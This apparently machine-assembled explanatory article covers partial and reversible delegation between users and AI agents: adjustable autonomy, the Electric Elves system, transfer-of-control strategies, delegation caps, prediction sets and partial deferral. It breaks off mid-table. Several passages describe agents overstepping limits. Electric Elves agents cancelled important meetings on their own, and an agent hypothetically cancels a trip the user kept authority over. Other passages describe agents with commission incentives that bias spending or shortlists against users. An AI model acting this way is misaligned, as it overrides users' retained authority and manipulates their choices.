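# Partial and reversible delegation: sharing a decision with an AI agent, or undoing it

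## Adjustable autonomy and the proposal to share or reverse decisions

Partial and reversible delegation covers the arrangements between leaving a decision to an AI agent and taking the whole decision back. An agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions for a person, called the user. In the simplest design, the agent either decides alone or hands the decision to the user. Partial and reversible delegation adds four more options. The agent can give the user authority over part of the decision, ask for input (information or advice) but keep the decision, act jointly with the user, or decide and let the user reverse the result.

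Partial and reversible delegation is part of the study of adjustable autonomy, in which the share of decisions an agent makes alone changes with the situation. In the late 1990s, researchers worked on adjustable autonomy for Mars missions, oil refineries and calendar software. Their main problem was deciding when an agent should transfer control, that is, give another party the authority to make a particular decision. Users often know things that the agent does not, but interruptions take up their time, and sometimes they do not answer.

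The four additions come from two sentences on future work near the end of *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). The rest of the article is about an office system that went wrong in instructive ways and the method its builders developed to fix it.

### Electric Elves

The three researchers worked at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a personal agent named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give research talks, ordered lunch and posted the user's whereabouts on a web page. It contacted the user through a dialog box on a workstation, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone.

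The most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Friday could decide for itself and tell the other agents whether its user would attend, or it could transfer control to the user, who was more likely to know. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a Palm, and the other people might already be waiting in the meeting room. Most earlier work had dealt with one agent and one user, so a slow reply didn't keep anyone else waiting.

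The first version of Friday learned its behaviour from examples, using a standard algorithm that builds decision trees (branching sets of rules). One tree predicted which action the user would prefer, and a second predicted whether the user wanted Friday to take that kind of decision alone. If the second tree predicted that the user did not, Friday asked the user and waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues wasted time in meeting rooms. The team therefore added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted on its own.

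That helped, but running the system around the clock led to what Scerri and colleagues call dramatic failures. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a time-out forced it to choose and it chose wrongly. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe was also signed up for a presentation he was unwilling to give, again after a time-out.

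The time-out returned control to the agent after a fixed time, regardless of the stakes or the quality of the agent's information. It also worked far better on some channels than on others. The researchers' later model assumes that a user is equally likely to answer at any moment. With their average response times, about 63 per cent of replies from a workstation would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of replies from a Palm. The agent would therefore usually end up deciding alone when the user was away from the desk.

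### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues blamed the one-shot choice between asking and acting. They replaced it with the transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance and follows until somebody makes the decision. Some steps transfer control to the user, another agent or back to the agent itself. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time for the decision, for instance by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has control for up to five minutes, after which the agent decides. The failed time-out was also a strategy of this kind, and the mistake was using it for every meeting.

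To compare strategies they calculate the expected utility of each from four elements:

- the expected quality of each party's decision, which covers both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do;
- the probability that a party replies by a given time;
- the wait cost, meaning the loss caused by leaving the decision unmade while someone is being consulted;
- the price and effect of actions that buy time.

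A decision's utility is its quality minus the wait cost at the moment somebody makes it. If the agent asks the user and takes control back at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Qᵤ(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) · [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Qᵤ and Qₐ are the quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W is the wait cost. The first term covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

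As an invented example, suppose a decision is worth 10 if the user makes it and 6 if the agent does. The user replies in time with probability 0.6, and waiting for that reply reduces the decision's value by 1. If no reply has come by the time-out, the agent can take back control, for a total reduction of 3, or keep waiting for a late reply, for a total reduction of 8.

| Strategy | Reply in time (0.6) | No reply in time (0.4) | Expected utility |
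|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Ask and wait for the user | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6.2 |
| Ask, then decide at the time-out | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6.6 |

The two asking strategies differ only when the user is slow. Waiting longer would then add 5 to the wait cost but gain only 4 in quality, so the agent should take control back. Scerri and colleagues prove the general rule that the agent should eventually take back a decision if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If a late reply brought the total cost to only 6, waiting would be better. If the chance of a timely reply fell below one half, the agent would do best not to ask at all.

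Postponing the meeting can improve on all three. If the agent does this at the time-out, it adds a cost of 1 but stops the wait cost at 3. If the user then replies half the time and the agent decides the other half, the slow branch is worth 4 instead of 3, and the whole strategy is worth 7.0. Postponement adds little when the user almost never replies or was about to reply anyway, and its value peaks between those extremes.

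The researchers also show that no single strategy is best in every case. If the wait cost does not accelerate and the user is equally likely to answer at every moment, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely, even if the total cost could become high. In other cases, the best plan may include any number of postponements.

The team implemented this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of possible situations, the actions available in them, and the probable results and rewards of those actions. An algorithm uses the model to work out the best action in each situation. The version for meetings had 2,800 situations per meeting. It gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which ruled out any repeat of the 50 small delays. Users could also forbid or require particular actions.

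Ten people in the research group used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the earlier catastrophes. The agents' remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too soon.

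This is decent evidence that the method was usable but much weaker evidence that it was optimal. The builders were among the users, they ran no parallel comparison with a simpler fix, and they concede that subjective feedback makes optimality hard to establish. Some users also adapted to the agents and began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classified them as late and moved the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later retrospective, draws lessons from the project about privacy and office norms as well as autonomy.

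To test the argument beyond one office, Scerri and colleagues simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. The best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. However, wait costs rose exponentially for every group in that test, which favours taking control back. Where costs rose very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step. Scheduling the researchers' own talks was also simple enough that three lines of code for "ask, then decide" closed the auctions for speaking slots at nearly the same times as the full decision process had.

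### The 2002 proposal

A transfer-of-control strategy is flexible about when control changes hands, but one party always holds the whole decision. In their section on future work, Scerri and colleagues suggest relaxing this. They write that an agent might transfer parts of a decision, for example by receiving input from a user "without transferring total control to him/her". The agent and user might also perform some actions collaboratively. Where actions are reversible, the agent could decide and leave the user free to reverse the decision.

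They hope that such generalisations would make the approach useful in more complex domains, but they give no definitions, equations or experiments for them. They also do not distinguish a partial transfer of authority from user input. A user who chooses the date of a meeting while the agent chooses the room has authority over part of the decision. If the user only gives input, such as mentioning that Thursdays are difficult, the agent may still book a Thursday.

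The 2002 model has no place for any of the four, for different reasons. It treats the user's reply as the decision, so it cannot account for a reply that only informs the agent. It gives control to one party at a time, and the researchers expressly set aside strategies that approach several parties at once, so it excludes joint action. It also ends when somebody decides, so it leaves out reversal, which needs a later stage in which the user notices the result, judges it and gives something up to undo it.

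The article comes closest to partial transfer when it reanalyzes another group's robot experiments. Goodrich and colleagues had tested ways of controlling robots remotely, including one in which the operator set waypoints and the robot worked out how to reach them. This would ordinarily count as a shared decision, but Scerri and colleagues modeled it as a complete transfer to the operator, with a gentler wait cost and somewhat lower decision quality. Their curves had the same general shape as the experimental ones, so the simplification was adequate for predicting how performance falls when operators neglect their robots. It cannot help a designer choose which part of a decision to hand over, because it does not represent the parts separately.

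One of their experiments bears indirectly on reversibility. They varied the cost of rescheduling a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. The count was highest at middling costs. When the cost was very high, Friday could safely decide against rescheduling. When it was low, mistakes did little harm, and Friday acted alone. Easy reversal would probably also make an agent more likely to act before asking. But the cost of rescheduling is a poor measure of how hard a decision is to reverse. Had Tambe spotted the cancelled meeting with the director within a minute, he could perhaps have restored it. By the next day the director might have filled the hour, and the model does not represent that difference.

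### The same ideas in current work on agents

Agents built on large language models now plan and carry out long tasks with web browsers, code and other tools, so how to divide decisions between user and agent is again a practical question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into levels by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. The paper illustrates the levels with a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model and tools the same across levels.

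| User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand and suggests actions | The plan and the whole workflow |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Division of tasks, direct edits, takeover at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and seeks advice | Feedback and requests for changes, perhaps with no means of takeover |
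| Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Consent, credentials, choice among alternatives |
| Observer | Makes every decision | An emergency off-switch |

Several of the 2002 suggestions match user roles described here. The collaborator divides up the task and works jointly with the agent. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The consultant supplies input. The approver must consent before a proposed action may go ahead, an option the 2002 passage does not mention separately.

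None of the roles is specifically for reversing the agent's decisions. A collaborator can rewrite what the agent has added to a shared document, and a consultant can have it redo earlier steps. That is enough when the product is a report, but it would not be enough if the agent had already sent an email. An observer can use the off-switch to revoke the agent's authority to act in the future, but this leaves everything it has already done in place.

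The two frameworks also differ in who sets the level of autonomy. Scerri and colleagues have the agent adjust it while a decision is pending. Feng and colleagues have the developer set it in the design, and they propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. An agent that waits five minutes for the user's answer and then acts without it is hard to place on such a scale, because the user's role changes partway through one decision. The levels are useful for describing a product to a buyer or regulator, but they do not specify what an agent should do when its user is unavailable, and Feng and colleagues list the timing of consultation among their open questions. They only sketch their examples and report no trials of the scheme.

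*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the older work is still useful on timing. The paper is part of a community report from AAMAS, the research field of autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Its main scenario resembles Electric Elves. A personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and email organises a busy week. It may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and if it asks for confirmation too often it stops being useful.

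Mirsky and colleagues recommend transfer-of-control strategies and later extensions, such as a 2009 model that handles disagreement between person and agent, as a basis for deciding when a modern agent should act, ask, seek authorisation or return control. They say such models must account for uncertainty about what tools will do, reversibility, permissions and human availability.

Some items on that list are newer than others. The 2002 model already included availability, as the probability of a reply, and the constraints that users could place on Friday were a rough form of permission. Reversibility was only an idea for later work. Mirsky and colleagues call for it but don't supply a model either. They add that the agent's actions may already be under way by the time the user answers, a complication that Friday's designers largely avoided.

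## Transferring part of a decision

A designer has to define the parts of a decision before a user or an agent can hand one over. The parts can be the stages of making the decision, the components of the result, or the set of options. A user who wants an agent to arrange a short trip could divide the decision in any of these ways.

| Way of dividing | What each party decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
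| By stage | Some of the steps in reaching the decision | The agent searches and compares, the user chooses, the agent books |
| By component | Some features of the result | The user picks the date, the agent picks the hotel |
| By option set | Either the limits or the choice within them | The user sets a maximum price, the agent picks any hotel below it |

The division by stage comes from research on how people work with machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A user who does only the choosing still gives up some influence over the choice, because the search and the analysis shape it. If the agent finds four of a town's forty hotels and ranks them by price, the user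 will probably never consider a quieter one that costs slightly more.

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) treats checking whether an action succeeded as a separate task to delegate. The user can keep the check, leave it to the same agent, give it to a third party or drop it. An agent that misread the date when it booked the hotel may well misread it again when it checks the booking, so the user has reason to keep the check even after delegating everything else.

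Two users who both delegate a hotel booking can give the agent very different amounts of authority. Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when the instructions specify the action completely, as in "reserve a double room at hotel A", and open when they specify only a result, as in "find me somewhere to stay". "Book a hotel if I need one" is open in another way, because the agent has to judge whether the user needs one. Some openness is usually unavoidable, since the user often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge to specify the whole task.

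Limiting the option set is the most general method. A user who fixes the date removes every trip on other days, so splitting a decision by component is one way of limiting the options. A limit can also apply to several components at once, such as a maximum price for the train and hotel together.

### When the parts depend on each other

Dividing a decision by component is safe if the components are separable. Strictly, components are separable if the value of the whole is the sum of a value for each component. Two parties can choose independently under the weaker condition that the best hotel is the same whatever the date, and the best date is the same whatever the hotel. Suppose the user values four possible trips as follows, perhaps because hotel A is close to Friday's events and hotel B to Saturday's.

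| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 10 | 3 |
| Saturday | 2 | 9 |

If the values were sums, the two diagonals would have the same total, but here they total 19 and 5. The weaker condition also fails, because hotel A is better on Friday and hotel B is better on Saturday. If Friday with hotel B were instead worth 8, Saturday with hotel A 7, and Saturday with hotel B 5, both diagonals would total 15. The user could then choose Friday and the agent could choose hotel A without consulting each other.

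With the original values, authority over the hotel is worth little to an agent that does not know the date. If it considers both dates equally likely, either hotel has an expected value of 6. If it knows the date, it can pick the matching hotel, and the average rises to 9.5. This gain of 3.5 is larger than the difference of 1 between the two good trips, so whether the agent knows the date matters more than which date the user picks.

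The order of the choices makes no difference if both parties know everything and want the same result. They choose Friday at hotel A either way. But suppose hotel A is full on Friday and only the agent knows. If the user goes first and commits to Friday, the agent can offer only hotel B, and that combination is worth 3. If the agent goes first, it chooses hotel B and the user responds with Saturday, a combination worth 9.

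Order also matters when interests differ. An agent that earns commission from hotel B will book it whatever the date, so a user who has already committed to Friday gets 3, while a user who picks the date after the agent picks the hotel gets 9. In both cases the user gains by choosing last. If the user had the private knowledge, such as knowing about a family dinner on Saturday, the user would do better to choose first.

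Falcone and Castelfranchi describe an extreme version of this, in which the agent may not know the rest of the user's plan and the user may not know how the agent will carry out its share. The two can then work together on a plan that neither knows in full, although between them they know every part. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this as a source of flexibility, which is true when the parts can be decided separately. When the parts depend on each other, a designer can hand over the date and the hotel together, or keep both choices provisional until one party has seen the whole trip.

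### Permission, consultation and user constraints

Users can set standing rules about which decisions the agent may not make alone, or which options it may not choose alone, so that they don't have to divide every decision afresh. In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) proposed two such rules for a prototype at the research institute SRI International. In the prototype, one person supervised agents that controlled simulated trucks and helicopters gathering information after a hurricane in Central America.

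A permission requirement obliges an agent to get the supervisor's approval before a certain class of action, such as abandoning any survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement passes a class of decisions to the supervisor, such as where to put staging bases. The supervisor's answer is binding, so "consultation" here means more than asking for advice. The supervisor decides one component of the agent's plan, whereas under a permission requirement the agent still makes the proposal and the supervisor can reject options one at a time.

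Each rule can include conditions about the agent's beliefs, goals and current activities. One example rule requires the agent to consult about staging bases when it is in radio contact, so that it doesn't wait for a supervisor it cannot reach.

Under a permission requirement, the agent ranks the plans that fit the situation and checks the highest-ranked one against the rules. If the plan needs permission and the supervisor refuses, the agent moves to the next plan until it finds a permissible one or runs out. A refusal removes one plan without indicating which plan the supervisor would prefer. If the agent has five plans and only the lowest-ranked is acceptable, the supervisor may have to refuse four times. The procedure also has no step for a supervisor who does not reply, a problem Electric Elves tried to solve with time-outs.

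The prototype enforced permission requirements but not yet consultation requirements, and Myers and Morley report no trials with human supervisors, so their work is best read as a precise design.

Rules that forbid or require certain plans can leave an agent with no plan it can follow. In an example from *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002), a supervisor has told the agents to take on any medical emergency that affects more than five people. Such an emergency arises while every vehicle is busy. The plans for taking it on need a free vehicle, so the only plan available is to ignore the emergency, which the supervisor's rule forbids.

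The supervisor obviously wanted somebody to respond. Myers and Morley therefore treat such rules as preferences rather than as a simple filter. Their method drops some of the rules where they clash, and looks for ways to change what the agents are already doing so that an excluded plan becomes possible. In the example, an agent could put aside a less urgent task to free a truck. They say that permission and consultation requirements do not give conflicting recommendations in this way, presumably because these requirements only bring the supervisor into the decision.

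Users of Electric Elves could likewise forbid or require whole situations as well as single actions. Some forbade their agents to move a meeting to lunchtime. A user who knew he would always answer if he was in his office at the time of a meeting could forbid his agent to do anything then except ask him.

If these constraints rule out every action in some situation, the agent has to avoid every earlier action that might lead to that situation. A requirement is stricter, because the agent must be certain to reach the required situation or action eventually.

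Scerri and colleagues measured how much such constraints narrow a decision. They merged all their users' constraints into ten distinct ones and applied them to a meeting model with 2,760 possible situations. The constraints removed 1,180 situations, or 43 per cent. In those that remained, the average number of permitted actions fell from about 3.3 to 2.5. The logarithm of the number of possible strategies fell by half, as it would if the number fell from 10^1,000 to 10^500. Working out the best strategy took 28 per cent less time, and 53 per cent less in an enlarged model with 4,400 situations.

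Even so, the ten constraints fell far short of a complete strategy. The agent still had to choose between two or three actions in a typical situation, and no single user was willing or able to supply all ten constraints. Prohibitions are a good way for users to rule out the mistakes they can foresee, but the agent also needs a method for choosing among the actions that remain.

### Authority over unforeseen cases

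Suppose the user has authority over the date of a trip and the agent over the hotel, and then a storm closes the railway. Neither has explicit authority to cancel the trip. Economists call this missing authority a residual right of control. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) study contracts that cannot list every possible event, and they use the term for the right to decide in the remaining cases.

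Any partial transfer gives this right to somebody, if only by default. Myers and Morley give it to the agent, which may act alone unless a rule restricts it, because they were interested in settings where agents need a high degree of autonomy. If the agent may do only what the user has listed, the user keeps the right. Such an agent will stop when the railway closes, even if the hotel would have given a full refund to anyone who cancelled within the hour.

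The choice depends on how much harm delay and mistakes would do, as with any transfer of control. When both would be harmful, the user could authorize the agent to take only holding measures, such as cancelling a refundable room. This limits the damage and leaves the larger decision to the user.

The wording of a task does not always show how far an agent will go on its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several ways an agent can try to be more helpful by departing from what the user delegated. In overhelp, it does everything asked and more, such as also booking a restaurant. In critical help, it reaches the requested result by a different route, such as booking another hotel when hotel A is full. In hyper-critical help, it serves an interest that the user did not consider, and neither performs the requested action nor fully achieves the requested result. An agent that cancels the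 trip because of the storm has arguably done this. The user may be grateful, but the agent has taken over the component that the user kept.

### How tight a limit should be

A user who sets a limit on an AI agent has to decide how much freedom to leave it. Holmström (1984), in *On the Theory of Delegation*, modeled this as a principal who lets a better-informed agent choose but limits the options. A simple version of the model can be solved exactly.

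Let θ be the right amount to spend on the hotel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user knows only that every value is equally likely, while the agent learns θ from its search. If the agent spends a, the user's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent prefers to spend θ + b, where b is a bias between 0 and one half. The agent might have this bias because its developer earns commission.

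If the user keeps the decision, the best fixed amount is 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the agent decides without restriction, it always overspends by b, and the loss is b². Now let the user set a cap c. The agent spends θ + b as long as this is below the cap, and otherwise it spends c. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

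Raising the cap slightly changes this by

dL/dc = b² − (1 − c)²

which is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is lowest. Substituting that value gives

L(1 − b) = b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

For a bias of 0.25, the best cap is 0.75. The agent reaches it whenever θ is above 0.5, which is half the time. When θ is below 0.5, the user's loss is the usual 0.0625. When θ is above 0.5, the agent spends 0.75, which is the average of θ over that range, and the expected loss falls to 0.021. The overall expected loss is 0.042.

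| Agent's bias b | User decides alone | Agent decides, no cap | Agent decides, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

A cap helps little if the agent's bias is small, because there is little to correct. At a bias of 0.4, an unrestricted agent does almost twice as much damage as an uninformed user, but an agent with a cap of 0.6 is still slightly better than no agent. At a bias of 0.5, the capped agent loses this advantage, and the user may as well fix the amount.

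Other kinds of limit do worse here. A minimum would raise the agent's spending, which is already too high. A gap in the middle of the permitted range would make the agent move to the nearest permitted amount, sometimes up and sometimes down, which would add errors without reducing the average bias. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, analyse more general preferences and probabilities and work out when the best rule is a single permitted range.

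The user does not need to know the bias exactly. Suppose it is 0.25. A user who believes it is 0.1 will set the cap at 0.9 and lose 0.046, and one who believes it is 0.4 will set the cap at 0.6 and lose 0.048. Both lose less than they would with no cap. The direction of the bias matters more, since a cap does nothing about an agent that spends too little. Nor does it prevent random mistakes within the permitted range. If the agent has no bias, a user who sets a cap of 0.75 loses about 0.005 because of it.

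### Shortlists chosen by the agent

The agent can also restrict what the user may choose, which gives it a lot of power. In the trip example, suppose the agent earns commission from hotel B and presents two options: Friday with hotel B, worth 3 to the user, and Saturday with hotel B, worth 9. The user freely picks Saturday, but the agent has left out the best trip and would have earned its commission from either option.

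The user loses only 1 here, the difference between the best trip overall and the best one on the list. The loss would be 7 if the list contained only Friday with hotel B. Whoever writes the list makes the whole decision if it has one option, and none of it if the list is complete. An honest agent has the same power, so it can cause just as large a loss by leaving out a good option by mistake.

An agent with a good record can improve a person's choices by restricting them. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies tasks with one right answer, such as naming what a picture shows. A classifier (a program that scores every possible label) produces a shortlist called a prediction set, and the person has to choose from it.

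The method for deciding how long the list should be is called conformal prediction. Suppose developers have 99 pictures with known labels and want the right label to be on the list about 90 per cent of the time. For each picture, they subtract the classifier's score for the right label from 1, so a high result means the classifier did badly. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. If that is 0.8, the list for a new picture includes every label with a score of at least 0.2. If the scores are 0.5 for bear, 0.3 for dog and 0.15 for cat, the person has to choose between bear and dog.

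If the right label is missing from the list, the person is certain to be wrong. A longer list is more likely to include it but makes the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that people do at least as well with a shorter list as with a longer one if both contain the right label, and their data supported this assumption on average. The assumption also speeds up the search for the best list length. If a person finds the right label on a long list, the system can infer that they would have found it on a shorter list that still contained it, so each answer provides evidence about several lengths.

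In the experiment, 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions on 19,200 combinations of pictures and lists. The strict version of the system required them to choose a label from the list, while the lenient version encouraged this but let them give another label. The strict version led to higher accuracy. The option to give another label helps only if people can tell when the correct one isn't on the list, and on average these participants used the option badly.

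That finding does not remove the worry about the hotel agent. The classifier had no incentive to favor any answer, and the researchers could measure how often its lists left out the right label. When the right answer is whatever the user prefers, there is no set of correct answers for calibrating the agent's lists. A user who suspects the agent's motives has good reason to insist on seeing other options.

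Even an accurate shortlist makes some people's answers worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a doctor might be right in 70 alone and in 80 with a shortlist. If the shortlist corrects 15 mistakes and causes 5 new ones, 5 patients are worse off despite the overall improvement.

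The list harms a doctor's decision if the doctor would have been right without it but is wrong with it. Nobody can observe the same doctor making the same decision both ways, so Straitouri and colleagues assume that a person who would succeed with a longer list would also succeed with a shorter one that contains the right answer. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would be right alone and the list omits the right answer. Developers can then estimate how often the list would cause harm from decisions that people have made unaided, before anybody uses the system. No experiment can confirm the assumption for individuals. A weaker version about averages can be tested, but it gives only a lower and an upper bound on the harm.

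Their method then finds list lengths that keep the average harm below a level chosen in advance. Using human predictions from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the list that produces the most right answers may still mislead more people who would have been right on their own than another list would. In medicine, a designer might reasonably accept lower accuracy to avoid overruling doctors who were right. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends prediction sets to several human experts working with one system.

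### Narrowing a series of actions

Unlike someone labelling a picture, an agent's user often has to make many decisions in a row, each of which changes what is possible next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested shortlists in a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the remaining fires may then spread to neighbouring tiles. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

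The researchers trained an AI to play the game by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. The AI scores each burning tile by how useful it would be to put out that fire. The system rescales the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and lets the player choose only tiles whose score is within a margin ε of the best. At a margin of 0, the player normally has one option and carries out the AI's choice, while at 1 the player can choose any burning tile. A small random bonus for the lower-ranked tiles makes the player's average result change smoothly with the margin, so an algorithm can search for the best setting without trying every value.

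The researchers recruited 1,600 participants online and paid them £9 an hour, doubling this for the best 10 per cent. Each participant played ten games after a short tutorial. The games were randomly assigned and used several margins. Results were best at a margin of about 0.1, where the system kept only the tiles with AI scores close to the highest.

At the best setting, players lost 29.65 per cent fewer tiles to fire than people who played without restrictions, and 2.31 per cent fewer than the AI alone. The AI alone would therefore have cut losses by about 28 per cent compared with unrestricted players. Nearly all of the improvement came from the AI, and the human choice within the shortlist added a little more.

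The small addition is still interesting because the AI played much better than people did, and they had to contribute something for the combination to beat it. The AI received the same state of the board that the players saw, so the players probably helped by choosing better among tiles that the AI scored almost equally. A doctor who has talked to the patient, or a traveller who knows about a family dinner, has information that the AI lacks and might add more, but this experiment did not test that.

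Some of the result follows from the design, because the margins range from the AI deciding to the person deciding, so the best setting should never do worse on average than either extreme. The best setting was also chosen from dozens tested, which may slightly exaggerate its advantage, though the combination beat the AI at several settings and the difference was statistically significant. Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy game. Their system uses the same margin in every situation, although a player might benefit from more freedom at some moments than at others.

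### Handing over parts of a sequence

In all these experiments, the person makes every choice, but from a shorter list. An agent that produces a long output, such as a report or a route, can instead complete most of it and hand over only the elements it is likely to get wrong. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) develops two ways of doing this. Earlier systems of this type either kept the whole output or passed all of it to an expert, which is wasteful if only a few elements are doubtful.

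In token-level deferral, a second program called a rejector decides whether the model or an expert supplies each token (a word or part of a word). It compares the model's likely error with the penalty for using the expert, which can include the expert's own errors. If the expert is the better choice, the expert supplies that token and the model continues from there. This deals with the dependence between parts that caused trouble in the trip example. An early mistake can spoil the rest of a sentence, but the model chooses each of its tokens based on the ones before it, including the expert's.

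Some experts cannot supply one element at a time. For such experts, Rayan and Tewari propose one-time deferral, in which the rejector picks a single point, the model produces everything before it and the expert completes the rest. They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through 50 cities. A fast neural network began the route, and a slower, more accurate optimisation program finished it.

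They tested both methods on one-sentence summaries of news articles, with a small language model as the agent and a larger version of it as the expert. They measured how well each method balanced quality against the amount handed over, compared with choosing at random what to defer.

| Method | Gain over random deferral, routes | Gain over random deferral, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that defers all or nothing | 6.2% | 0.4% |
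| One-time deferral | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Token-level deferral | Not tested | 7.6% |
| Perfect choice of what to defer | 100% | 15.5% |

For summaries, deferring single tokens achieved about half of the possible gain, while all-or-nothing deferral achieved almost none of it. The 2.4 per cent improvement from one-time deferral varied so much between the five test runs that it may not be real. However, a rejector that could hand over at any position did worse than one with fewer handover points to choose from, probably because neighbouring points are nearly equivalent and hard to tell apart.

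The experts in these tests were a larger model and an optimisation program. Rayan and Tewari say that the expert could be a person, but their measure counts only the tokens handed over. A person who supplies three words of a summary must also read the article and the words before each gap, and would be interrupted three times instead of once. The best unit for human experts is therefore probably larger than a word, perhaps a sentence or a section. Rayan and Tewari suggest intermediate units, such as continuous stretches of a sequence, for later work.

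## Asking for the user's input while the agent keeps the decision

An agent that asks for the user's input but keeps the decision can combine the answer with information that the user doesn't have. The drawback for the user is that the agent decides how much the answer counts, whereas an expert who fills in three words of a summary has decided those three words.

### Four requests that look alike

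Suppose an agent arranging a trip displays "Morning flight, £180?" above two buttons, Yes and No. It might be asking whether this is the flight a colleague booked (a fact), whether the user would like to fly in the morning (a preference), whether the flight is sensible at this price (advice), or whether it may buy the ticket (approval). The screen is the same in all four cases, but the agent should treat an answer, or the lack of one, differently in each.

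| Request | Effect of the answer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Evidence, which the agent can check against other sources | The agent looks elsewhere or uses its best estimate |
| Preference | Evidence of what the user wants, or a binding choice if the agent has undertaken to follow it | The agent uses its best estimate and tells the user so |
| Advice | A recommendation that the agent may reject | The agent decides without it |
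| Approval | "No" forbids the action, and "yes" permits it without requiring it | The agent does not act |

How an agent treats silence matters most when it needs the user's approval. In Electric Elves, the agent made the decision itself if its user did not reply within five minutes, which is reasonable if the agent is only asking for input. An agent that applied the same time-out to a payment would be notifying the user rather than asking for approval. Approval also covers only the price the user agreed to, so the user has not consented to the new price if the fare rises to £260 before the agent pays.

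Questions about preferences are harder to classify, since the user's answer can be either input or a partial transfer of the decision. A designer should make clear which it is, because a user who thinks their answer settled the time will be annoyed to receive a ticket for a different one.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and any wait cost. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. The agent works out the best action after each possible answer, averages the results according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the expected value of acting at once:

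Value of information = Σ Pr(answer) · max E[U(action) | answer] − max E[U(action)]

Here U is the value of an action to the user, E is an expectation, and each maximum is over the available actions.

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the user prefers the morning flight, and the right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. An agent that acts without asking books the morning flight, for an expected value of 7. If the user's answer were certain to be right, the agent would always book the right flight, for a value of 10, so the answer is worth 3.

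Real answers are less reliable. The user may misread the times or press the wrong button, and the agent may misunderstand a typed reply. If the answer is right 90 per cent of the time, the four possible cases have these probabilities:

| | User answers "morning" | User answers "evening" |
|---|---|---|
| User prefers morning | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| User prefers evening | 0.03 | 0.27 |

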